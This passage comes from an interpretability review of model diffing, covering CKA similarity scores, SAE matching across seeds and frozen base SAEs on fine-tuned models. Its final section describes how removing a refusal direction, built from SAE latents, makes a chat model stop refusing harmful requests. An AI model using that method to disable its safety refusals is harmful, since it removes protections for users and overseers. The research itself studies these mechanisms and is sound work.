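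This is a success, but comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version doesn't require finding which layers correspond, because that is already known. The scores also differ less on some networks. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, every score passed. They also found that the agreement between two image classifiers in a late layer with 64 units came from only about ten shared directions, the same as the number of image classes.

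In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a score should register changes that affect what a representation can do and stay low for changes that don't. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, smallest first. They called a change detectable once the distance from the original representation exceeded the distance between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. They also tracked the accuracy of a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the activations. Before any deletions, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for chance.

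| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA detects the loss earliest, but it fails a separate test because it is too sensitive to the random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of a BERT trained with a different seed than from any other layer in its own network.

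The Procrustes distance is the squared distance that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Ding and colleagues favour it because it depends less on the largest directions. In the worked example, the added direction brings the distance to 0.25% of its maximum, which is still very small but about fifty times the change in CKA.

One experiment by Ding and colleagues comes close to model diffing. It used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned from the same weights with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on misleading pairs, where the two sentences share words but one does not follow from the other. They computed the distances from activations on ordinary sentences only, then checked whether larger distances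 went with larger gaps in accuracy on the misleading pairs. The rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA.

So a whole-representation score can reflect a behavioural difference that does not show up on the test text, though CKA did so least of the three. The result held only weakly when the copies also differed in their pre-training seeds. CKA's correlations with accuracy on two other stress tests were then 0.23 and 0.12, and no score did much better.

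### A few extreme tokens

Because CKA weights directions by variance, a handful of unusual activations can decide it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove this for a simple change. Take two identical sets of activations and, in one of them, move some of the points a distance $c$ in a fixed direction. As $c$ grows, CKA tends to

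$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

Here $S$ is the smaller of the two groups, moved or unmoved, $\rho$ is its share of the points, and $\bar{x}_S$ is its mean. The middle denominator is the average squared length of all the activations. $D$ is the effective number of dimensions, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which is about 4 for the base model in the worked example. With 10,000 such activations, moving a single point of typical length can lower CKA to about 0.0002.

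A single point has to move very far to have that effect, but a larger group can move less. In an image classifier, Davari and colleagues shifted one group of activations in a direction that kept it on the same side of the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to zero, but a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy.

Language models produce extreme points without any tampering, such as Qwen's very long activations at the first token of a text. In the worked example, the 99 small directions alone give activations a length of about 10. If one token in a hundred had an activation of length 100 along some further direction, that direction's variance would be about 99. The large direction that dominates the example could therefore come entirely from the first tokens of hundred-token texts. If fine-tuning doesn't change the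 activations at those tokens, CKA will be close to 1 almost regardless of what happens at the others. It is sensible to drop first tokens here too, as researchers already do when they train crosscoders.

Davari and colleagues also manipulated CKA by further training a classifier to keep its outputs the same while moving the CKA values between its layers towards a chosen target. They could make all layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.4% and 85.5%. In another run, the chart of CKA values took the shape of a Christmas tree. When they examined how training had raised the similarity, they found that it had moved part of one image class in a single direction, much as in their theorem.

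High scores can mislead as well. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with an untrained one and one that had memorised random labels. CKA between the early layers was fairly high, although their filters were very different. All the networks received the same images, so some of the shared structure may come from the images.

### Too few tokens

CKA also has a statistical bias that matters when a comparison uses few prompts. In both models' tables, each token's dot product with itself is positive and usually large, so these diagonal entries raise the score even when the activations are unrelated. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others that had 10 to 250,000 columns. The standard score rose with the number of columns, while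 a debiased version stayed near zero.

A cited approximation for the expected score between unrelated random data reduces to $P/(P+N+1)$ when both models have $P$ coordinates and the score is computed over $N$ tokens. With 4,096 coordinates, the expected score is about $4096/(N+4097)$.

| Tokens | CKA expected from unrelated noise |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

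Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, which lowers the effective $P$ and therefore the bias. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA stabilized by about 10,000 images. But comparing two models on 200 prompts about a single topic, with one activation per prompt, could give a high score even if their representations have little in common.

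The debiased score fixes this with little extra computation by removing the contribution of the diagonal entries, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a version that works batch by batch, so the activations don't all have to be held in memory. As a control, Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that activations are paired incorrectly, and computing the score again. When they did this with brain recordings and image models, the standard score hardly changed, which means that most of it didn't depend on which image the person was seeing. The debiased score for the shuffled data was zero.

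### Similar outputs, different representations

A better estimator does not settle how representation relates to behaviour. In the earlier result from Nielsen and colleagues, nearly identical predictions came from dissimilar representations. They built a series of model pairs in which the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of predictions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

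*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves that if two models' logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) are close on average, the mean CCA correlation between their last vectors must be high. The paper also derives a bound from the KL divergence between the models' probabilities, but this bound is too loose to guarantee similarity in practice. It contains a factor of $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest probability that either model assigns. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/100,000, so the factor is at least 53 million.

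In the paper's experiments, student networks learned to imitate a teacher, some by matching its probabilities and others by matching its logits. On a synthetic task, both kinds reached 99.9% accuracy, but the mean CCA correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for students that matched probabilities and 0.999 for those that matched logits. On CIFAR-100, a set of natural images, the probability-matching students had 48% accuracy and a correlation of 0.52, while the logit-matching students had 49% accuracy and a correlation of about 0.77. In a third test, on pictures of birds, a linear classifier could recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's activations, but it did barely better than guessing with the probability-matching students. The students had their own random seeds, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so fine-tuning should usually preserve more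 of the original representation.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how the representation and output are related in networks with two linear layers, where the output is $W_2W_1x$ and the representation is $W_1x$. As with the final vectors discussed earlier, any invertible matrix $Q$ can transform the representation without changing the output, provided $W_2$ undoes it. Such a $Q$ could make one direction ten times as strong, as in the last row of the first table, and reduce CKA to 0.72 without affecting the output. (In a transformer's residual stream, this change would affect the output because it alters the length by which RMSNorm divides.) Changing only $W_2$ can also change the output while leaving the representation the same.

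They extended this result to a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They used further optimisation to rearrange its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any image in the training set.

Braun and colleagues also identify when similarity does track the task. In their linear networks, good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs put few constraints on the representation. But the networks most robust to noise in the weights all share the same table of similarities between inputs, which is determined by the training data. Ordinary training may favour such networks, which would help explain why CKA often gives sensible results, though nobody has shown that a given fine-tuned language model is a solution of this kind.

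*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion by defining similarity more strictly. If representations are similar for the purpose of reconstructing the entire input, they are also similar for every task that depends only on the input. A CKA close to 1 does not prove this kind of similarity, because a task may depend on a direction with very little variance.

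### What a score licenses

CKA can be defended as a coarse measure of similarity. Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation should count. They argue that variance is a reasonable choice because networks trained from different starting points agree on the components with the most variance. Such coarse comparisons have revealed real faults. In a classifier that they had made eight times as deep, CKA scored more than half of the layers as nearly the same as the last one, and a separate test confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

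Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA, because the changes they studied do not arise in many applications. They recommend using several scores together and being especially careful when nobody knows how a model was trained. Similarity scores are therefore easier to trust for a model fine-tuned in one's own laboratory than for a downloaded model being audited.

A similarity score also needs a baseline. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, tests them on groups of models built to be similar within each group and different between groups. A comparable baseline here is the CKA between two models fine-tuned from the same base with different seeds. If the base model is at least as similar to each fine-tuned model as they are to each other, there is little sign of a systematic change.

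If the CKA estimate is debiased, uses ample text and excludes the extreme tokens, a high score shows that the directions with the most variance still arrange these tokens as they did in the base model. That is good evidence against a wholesale reorganisation at that layer. New features may still have appeared, and a dictionary trained on the base model may no longer work. For example, if fine-tuning rotated all the activations in the same way, CKA would be 1, but the old decoder vectors would point in the wrong directions.

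A low score is a reason to look for the cause. If the score recovers when the activation vectors with the largest norms are removed, a few tokens were responsible. If it stays low, a high-variance part of the representation has changed on this text. Finding out whether that change matters for what later layers compute takes a further test, such as model stitching, which feeds one model's activations into the other's later layers.

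Neither result identifies specific features, because CKA adds up contributions from all directions, and the individual contributions can't be recovered from the total. In the worked example, replacing all 99 small directions gives a score of 0.990, and so does keeping every old direction and adding 201 new ones of variance 1.

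## Dictionaries learned separately and then matched

The most direct way to find which features changed is to train one SAE on the base model's activations and another on the fine-tuned model's, using the same text. Researchers then pair latents across the two dictionaries by similarity and report any latent without a close match as a difference between the models.

### The matching procedure

The similarity between two latents can be measured by direction, as the cosine between their decoder vectors, or by firing pattern, as the correlation between their activation strengths. Cosines are meaningful only if the two models' activation spaces line up, which is a fair assumption after ordinary fine-tuning. Correlations still work if one model's space is rotated relative to the other's, but both models must be run on the same tokens. According to *SharedSAE*, earlier work that matched SAEs of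 different models by correlation paired only a minority of latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They count a latent as shared if matching on encoder vectors and matching on decoder vectors give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. A simpler rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can have the same partner.

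The two rules can disagree. Suppose two base latents point 20 degrees to either side of one chat latent. Both have a cosine of 0.94 with it, so the nearest-neighbour rule matches both to it, while one-to-one matching pairs it with only one and counts the other as lost. This is rare in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used nearest neighbours and found that about 98% of the matched latents were the same under either rule.

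Any matching method must ignore the order and scale of the latents, which are arbitrary. If the columns of $D$ are the decoder vectors and $f$ lists the strengths, then

$$Df = (DS^{-1}P^\top)(PSf)$$

for any matrix $P$ that reorders the latents and any diagonal matrix $S$ of positive scale factors. The pairing step takes care of the order, and the usual length-one convention takes care of the scale.

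If every unmatched latent in a comparison of two models reflected a difference between them, two SAEs trained on the same model would match completely.

### When sparse dictionary learning has a unique answer

Suppose activations are sparse sums, $x = Df$, where $D$ has $m$ columns and at most $k$ entries of $f$ are non-zero on any input. Then $D$ and $f$ are unique, apart from order and scale, if $f$ is sparse enough, the columns of $D$ are not too similar, and the data contain enough different combinations of columns.

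Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, express the requirements on sparsity and similarity as the spark condition. This condition holds if no two different lists of strengths, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, give the same activation. The five-latent dictionary from the first worked example fails it for $k = 2$, because five times latent 4 equals three times latent 1 plus four times latent 2. They prove that if the condition holds and the data cover every combination of $k$ latents often enough, the original dictionary is the only one of its size that reconstructs the data exactly with $k$ latents per input, up to order and scale.

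The proof works with subspaces. Inputs that use the same $k$ elements fill a $k$-dimensional subspace. With enough such inputs, at least $k$ of them must also share a set of latents in the other dictionary, so that dictionary must contain the same subspace. This holds for every combination of $k$ elements, and the individual elements lie where the subspaces intersect.

The theorem requires an impossible amount of data. Even when strengths are drawn at random, it takes $k+1$ inputs from every combination of active elements, and a dictionary of 16,384 elements with 64 active at a time has more than $10^{180}$ combinations.

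Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) show in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that far fewer samples are enough in a simpler case. Their dictionary has exactly as many elements as dimensions, and each element is active at random, independently of the others. The number of samples only has to grow in proportion to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the dimension. For 4,096 dimensions, $n \log n$ is about 34,000. The argument relies on mixtures of elements being less sparse than the elements themselves. If two elements are each active on 1% of inputs, a mixture of the two is active on almost 2%, so the true elements are the sparsest ones available. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that provably finds the true elements, but only when the number of active elements per input is at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{n}$.

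For SAEs, it also matters whether training with an L1 penalty would find the unique dictionary. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) studies the dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly with the smallest total of absolute strengths. It again assumes as many elements as dimensions, and requires the elements to be incoherent, meaning no two have a large cosine. If there are $K$ elements and the number of samples is proportional to $K \log K$, the true dictionary is very probably a local minimum of this total, even if many samples are not sparse. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the result to dictionaries with more elements than dimensions, as in SAEs.

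At a local minimum, no small change improves the objective. Training that starts near the true dictionary should therefore settle there, but training that starts elsewhere may settle on a different dictionary. Gribonval and Schnass typically found no false minima in two-dimensional simulations, but left the general case open.

### Conditions that trained SAEs break

Most of these theorems assume the dictionary has the right number of elements, which nobody knows for a language model. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that a dictionary that is somewhat too large can still contain some of the true elements. For example, if there are 10,000 true elements and each occurs in just two of the combinations in the data, a dictionary of 12,000 must contain at least 8,000 of them, with an error proportional to the noise. The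 guarantee weakens as elements occur in more combinations.

A dictionary that is too small is a more likely problem. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that such a dictionary still recovers the most common features if it allows the right number of active latents. A feature is covered by this result if it is active often enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. The theorem doesn't cover rarer features, so two dictionaries may treat those differently.

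The researcher also chooses the number of active latents, and may choose wrongly. Peng and colleagues prove that if enough combinations of features occur, a smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many elements on some inputs. An SAE that allows too many active latents may therefore permit a different solution.

Features in text are also far from independent. For example, a sentence that mentions Djokovic is usually about tennis. If two features always fire together, no method can separate them. Finally, the SAE's objective has many local optima, which Paulo and Belrose say is why SAEs trained from different starting weights disagree.

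### How many latents match between seeds

It is easy to measure the size of the problem by training two SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. Every mismatch between the two dictionaries is then a product of the method.

| Experiment | Activations | Latents | Matched between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
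| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | 30% |

Part of the gap comes from Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition of a match, and part from their larger dictionaries. In their tests on Pythia, increasing the dictionary size or the number of active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. The share of latents that appeared in only one SAE fell slowly as they added seeds, and was still about 35% across nine SAEs.

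Unmatched latents can still seem to represent real features. One of Paulo and Belrose's fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. The latent it was paired with from the other seed fired on fragments of longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Anyone who found such a latent only in the chat model's dictionary could easily mistake it for something the model had learned in fine-tuning.

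Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs to estimate how often each latent reappears. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in no more than 5% of them. Training on more tokens, up to 10 billion, reduced the share of these unstable latents until it levelled off near 8%, so more training alone does not remove them.

The type of SAE had a larger effect. With the L1 penalty and about 62 active latents per token, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations. With a fixed 64 active latents, 9.8% were unstable, and the SAE explained 89% of the variance. BatchTopK gave almost the same figures as the fixed limit. An L1 dictionary therefore gives a cleaner baseline for matching but explains less of the variance.

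Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable decoder vectors also described those of other SAEs well, so the unstable latents are not pure noise. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness theory predicts this, because any three directions in a plane violate the spark condition once two of them can be active together. Two unmatched latents may therefore come from different ways of dividing up a subspace that both models share.

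Unstable latents also matter less individually. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them from the reconstruction did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the unstable latents' lower firing rate.

Changing the training text is a harder test than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, using activations from two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across collections. For principal components, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%. Much of what SAEs recover therefore does not depend on the text, but comparing a base SAE trained on one collection with a chat SAE trained on another would add many false differences.

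### Absorption and hedging

Feature absorption is one of two known ways that correlated features create false mismatches. In feature absorption, a latent for a specific concept activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for words starting with L that doesn't activate on "lion" because another latent already represents that word.

Suppose the general feature has direction $p$, the specific one has direction $c$ at right angles to it, and they fire on "lion" with strengths 2 and 1. One SAE may learn $p$ and $c$ and use two latents on that word. Another may learn $p$ and the combined direction $(2p + c)/\sqrt{5}$, and use only the combined latent. The cosine between $c$ and the combined direction is 0.45, so matching with a threshold of 0.7 would count one latent as lost and another as gained, although the activations are identical.

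Matching by firing pattern would pair these two latents correctly, since both fire exactly on "lion", but it may fail for the general latents. If so many other words have their own latents that the absorbed version fires on just 20% of the feature's occurrences, its correlation with the unabsorbed version is also only about 0.45.

Peng and colleagues observed the same pattern for inputs starting with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, the general latent fired on 96% of inputs starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". With 2,048 latents, it fired on only 24% and 34%, and separate latents for "ab" and "ap" fired on most of the rest. General latents reappeared in much larger SAEs, and the drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so the limit on active latents may be the main cause. The training method *C²R* reduces absorption without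 worsening reconstruction by penalising latents with similar directions for firing together.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and some features are correlated, it merges parts of the correlated features into one latent because this lowers the reconstruction error. This merging, called feature hedging, gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

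For example, suppose that a second feature of equal strength, at right angles to the first, is active on half of the first feature's tokens and has no latent of its own. If the first feature's latent fires with constant strength, the error is smallest when its decoder vector includes half of the second direction. The decoder vector's cosine with the first feature's true direction is then 0.89. With five such additional features, the cosine is 0.67, which is below the usual threshold. If another SAE happens to have latents for the additional features, including their directions in the first feature's decoder vector would not reduce its error, so the two SAEs' latents for the first feature would not match.

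Fine-tuning can also change how often features occur together. If two features coincide more often in the chat model, a hedging latent that tracks the first will point further towards the second, even though neither feature's direction has changed. In the comparison, this change in co-occurrence looks like a change in feature direction.

Absorption is probably not the main reason that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with longer training, whereas the mismatch between seeds decreases. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test may not suit MLP activations.

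### A seed baseline for comparing base and chat models

In a hypothetical example, each dictionary has 16,384 latents. Two SAEs trained on the base model with different seeds match on 60% of their latents, while an SAE trained on the base model and one trained on the chat model match on 55%.

| Comparison | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Base and base, different seeds | 60% | 6,554 |
| Base and chat, different seeds | 55% | 7,373 |

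Of the 7,373 base-model latents with no match in the fine-tuned model, about 6,554 (89%) would be expected to go unmatched because of the seeds alone. Someone who ran only the comparison between the two models would report all 7,373 as lost. The excess is about 819 latents, but the match rates are not enough to identify which ones.

The figure of 819 also leaves out latents that fine-tuning changed but that would have gone unmatched anyway. If fine-tuning affects reproducible and unreproducible latents equally often, it must change 8.3% of the dictionary, or about 1,365 latents, to lower the match rate from 60% to 55%, since 0.60 × (1 − 0.083) = 0.55. About 546 of those would have gone unmatched without fine-tuning.

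The baseline should also include pairs of SAEs trained on the chat model, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability varied between models and layers. If two chat SAEs matched on only 50% of their latents, a 55% match between a base SAE and a chat SAE would not indicate a change.

Repeated runs can narrow the search to individual latents. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8,550 latents were stable. If one of these is missing from a single SAE trained on a fine-tuned model, the seed could still be the cause, and it could explain up to about 430 such absences. If the latent is missing from five SAEs with independent seeds, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. However, stable latents tend to represent common features. They fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, so a feature for a rare trigger might never count as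 stable.

Two dictionaries can also do the same job even when many of their latents are unmatched. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares SAEs trained separately on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. When inserted into the instruction-tuned model, the two SAEs had nearly the same effect on its loss at every layer tested except the deepest. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the deepest layer most, but it does not show that the SAEs' latents match.

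### The case for separate training

Lindsey and colleagues expected the randomness of SAE training to make it hard to group matching latents afterwards, whereas crosscoders group them during training. But separate training has a clear advantage, because each SAE can learn whatever latents suit its own model without having to fit the other.

In *SharedSAE*, a single dictionary for four models from different developers kept 96.6% of the explained variance of dedicated SAEs. The activation strengths of its latents also correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. Some of this agreement may come from the training objective, which rewards latents that can reconstruct every model's activations. Separate training does not push the dictionaries to agree, so a match between them is stronger evidence that both models have the feature.

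Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights to test whether the matches come from using the same text and procedure. Most of the agreement between seeds disappeared, so the trained model must be responsible for much of it. The SAEs also need to start from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, and they suspect that another team's success in matching its latents across layers depended on this.

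Separate dictionaries can also be made more reproducible before matching. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Doing this for both models should reduce false differences, but it multiplies the compute needed for training and again favours common features over rare ones.

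## Comparing both models in a basis fixed beforehand

SAEs trained separately disagree from seed to seed, so matching their latents produces false differences even when fine-tuning has changed nothing. One way to avoid matching is to train an SAE on the base model, freeze it and run it on both models. Latent 500 then has the same encoder weights and the same decoder vector in both cases, so any change in its strength must come from the activations. Let $x^B$ and $x^F$ be the two models' activations on the same token, and $e^B$ and $e^F$ the parts that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The difference between the models is then

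$$x^F - x^B = \sum_i \big(f_i(x^F) - f_i(x^B)\big)\, d_i + (e^F - e^B)$$

The sum describes the change latent by latent. Whatever the dictionary cannot express goes into the reconstruction error, where it has no label.

However, the error may capture only part of a new feature. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature that fires with strength 5. Its direction has a cosine of 0.6 with one existing decoder vector, and its cosines with the others are too small to make those latents fire. If the encoder simply projects activations onto decoder vectors, the existing latent rises by 3 and a remainder of length 4 goes into the error. Someone looking only at the latents would conclude that an old feature had become stronger. A frozen dictionary can only show changes in old latents, so a claim that fine-tuning reuses old features also needs support from a small error or a successful intervention.

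### The base model's SAE on the chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, measured the error. They trained separate SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three small models, using the same general text for every SAE. They then replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and recorded the model's loss, which rises as its next-token predictions get worse.

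| Chat model | Loss without an SAE | Loss with chat SAE | Loss with base SAE | Variance explained by chat SAE | Variance explained by base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76% | 59% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79% | Below zero |

On Mistral, the base SAE does almost as well as the chat model's own SAE. For comparison, setting the activations to zero would raise the loss to 10.37. Kissane and colleagues take the base SAE's performance as suggestive evidence that the base and chat models' residual streams are often extremely similar. On Gemma, the base SAE fails completely, which they attribute to an unusually large difference between the base and chat models' weights.

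A lower loss does not always come with more explained variance. On Qwen, the base SAE gives a lower loss than the chat SAE but explains much less of the variance. For model diffing, explained variance matters more, because a feature can be new without affecting predictions on general text. Even on Mistral, the unexplained share rises from 31% to 39%, which could include features that the base dictionary lacks.

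These figures exclude the extreme activations, which occur mostly at the first token of a text and make up less than 1% of the total. Neither SAE can reconstruct the other model's extreme activations. Kissane and colleagues fixed this on Mistral by training the base SAE further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. The resulting SAE was about as accurate as the chat SAE and used fewer latents per token. But it is no longer the base model's dictionary, so using it means the models are not compared in a basis fixed beforehand.

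A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same split in models tuned for particular tasks. The activations of a Mistral model tuned for mathematics had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the base model. Using the base SAE's reconstructions raised the tuned model's loss by 0.16, compared with 0.15 for the base model. For a version of Gemma v1 2B tuned for Python from the instruction-tuned model, the average cosine similarity was only 0.67, and the reconstructions raised the loss by 4.21, compared with 0.51 for the base model.

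The Gemma result also shows that latents can mislead when the SAE no longer fits the model. In a sample of 256,000 tokens, 48% of the latents never fired in the base model, compared with only 0.1% in the tuned one. In a sample of 100 newly active latents, none exceeded an activation strength of 1.1, and the project attributes their firing to directions that had become slightly misaligned. An auditor who only counted newly active latents could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had created thousands of features. Auditors should therefore check the reconstruction error before interpreting any latent.

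### Stable reconstruction, different latents

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested transfer on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Most of the deterioration came from the change in text. Moving from pre-training text to conversations raised the base SAE's unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Reconstruction barely deteriorated for the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

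They argue that similar activations cannot fully explain why the SAEs transfer. When both models read the same pre-training text, their activations had a cosine below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On those tokens, Galichin and colleagues computed two ratios:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x^F - \hat{x}^F\rVert^2}{\lVert x^F - x^B\rVert^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|A^B \cap A^F|}{|A^B \cup A^F|}$$

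Here $\hat{x}^F$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation, and $A^B$ and $A^F$ are the sets of latents active in each model. The first ratio, averaged over tokens, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The second ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the models shared about 18 to 67 of the 100 latents that fire in each model on every token. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts by changing when and how strongly they fire, which they call feature drift.

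In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found a similar contrast in Gemma 3 1B. Chopra trained a fresh copy of the instruction-tuned version on each of four tasks and encoded the activations with a frozen SAE of 262,144 latents. The table gives the cosines before and after training on 2,000 examples for three of the tasks.

| Task | Layer | Cosine of activations | Cosine of latent strengths |
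|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Logical inference | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 0.996 | 0.894 |
| Arithmetic | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra connects this result with earlier work by Kissane and colleagues and describes that work as evidence that base SAEs are fragile after fine-tuning. But their main finding was that the SAEs transferred in two of three model families. The two results are compatible because Kissane and colleagues measured reconstruction, while Chopra measured which latents fire and how strongly. The latents that fire can change while the description stays sparse and accurate. In the five-latent example, moving the activation from (3, 4, 2) to (4, 4, 2) switched on a latent without causing any reconstruction error.

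The disagreement is over what the change in latents means. Chopra reasons that since the SAE is frozen, any change in its output reflects a genuine change in the model. That is correct, but the size of the change also depends on the encoder. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length. The encoder also subtracts an offset before it computes latent strengths, which removes much of what the activations have in common. For example, if two activations share a component of length 5 and each has a further component of length 1, with all three at right angles, their cosine is 25/26, or 0.96. Subtracting the shared component reduces the cosine to zero. Small shifts across a threshold then switch latents on or off.

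A null comparison would show how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning. One could add a random vector to each token's base activation, with the same norm as the actual change on that token, and measure how far the latent cosine and the overlap between active latents fall. If they fell as far as they did after fine-tuning, the changed latents would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

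The same question arises for Chopra's attempt to name the affected concepts. Chopra found the main directions in which activations had moved, pushed base activations along them and recorded which latents switched on or off. Some of these latents were unrelated to the training task, which Chopra takes as a sign that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features. But superposition would cause some of these switches anyway, because most feature directions overlap slightly.

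### Refusal and persona features

Galichin and colleagues used refusal in Gemma 2 2B to test whether drifting latents affect behaviour. Earlier work had found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. This direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it from the activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

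They ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more strongly each one fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. For each ranking, they combined the decoder vectors of the top 64 latents, using no negative weights, to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible. They then used each approximation to intervene on the chat model.

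| Result | Ranked on the chat model | Ranked on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the approximation | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | About 50% | Under 5% |

Only five latents appeared in both sets. So refusal can be switched off using latents from the base dictionary that fire on harmful requests in the chat model but mostly do not in the base model.

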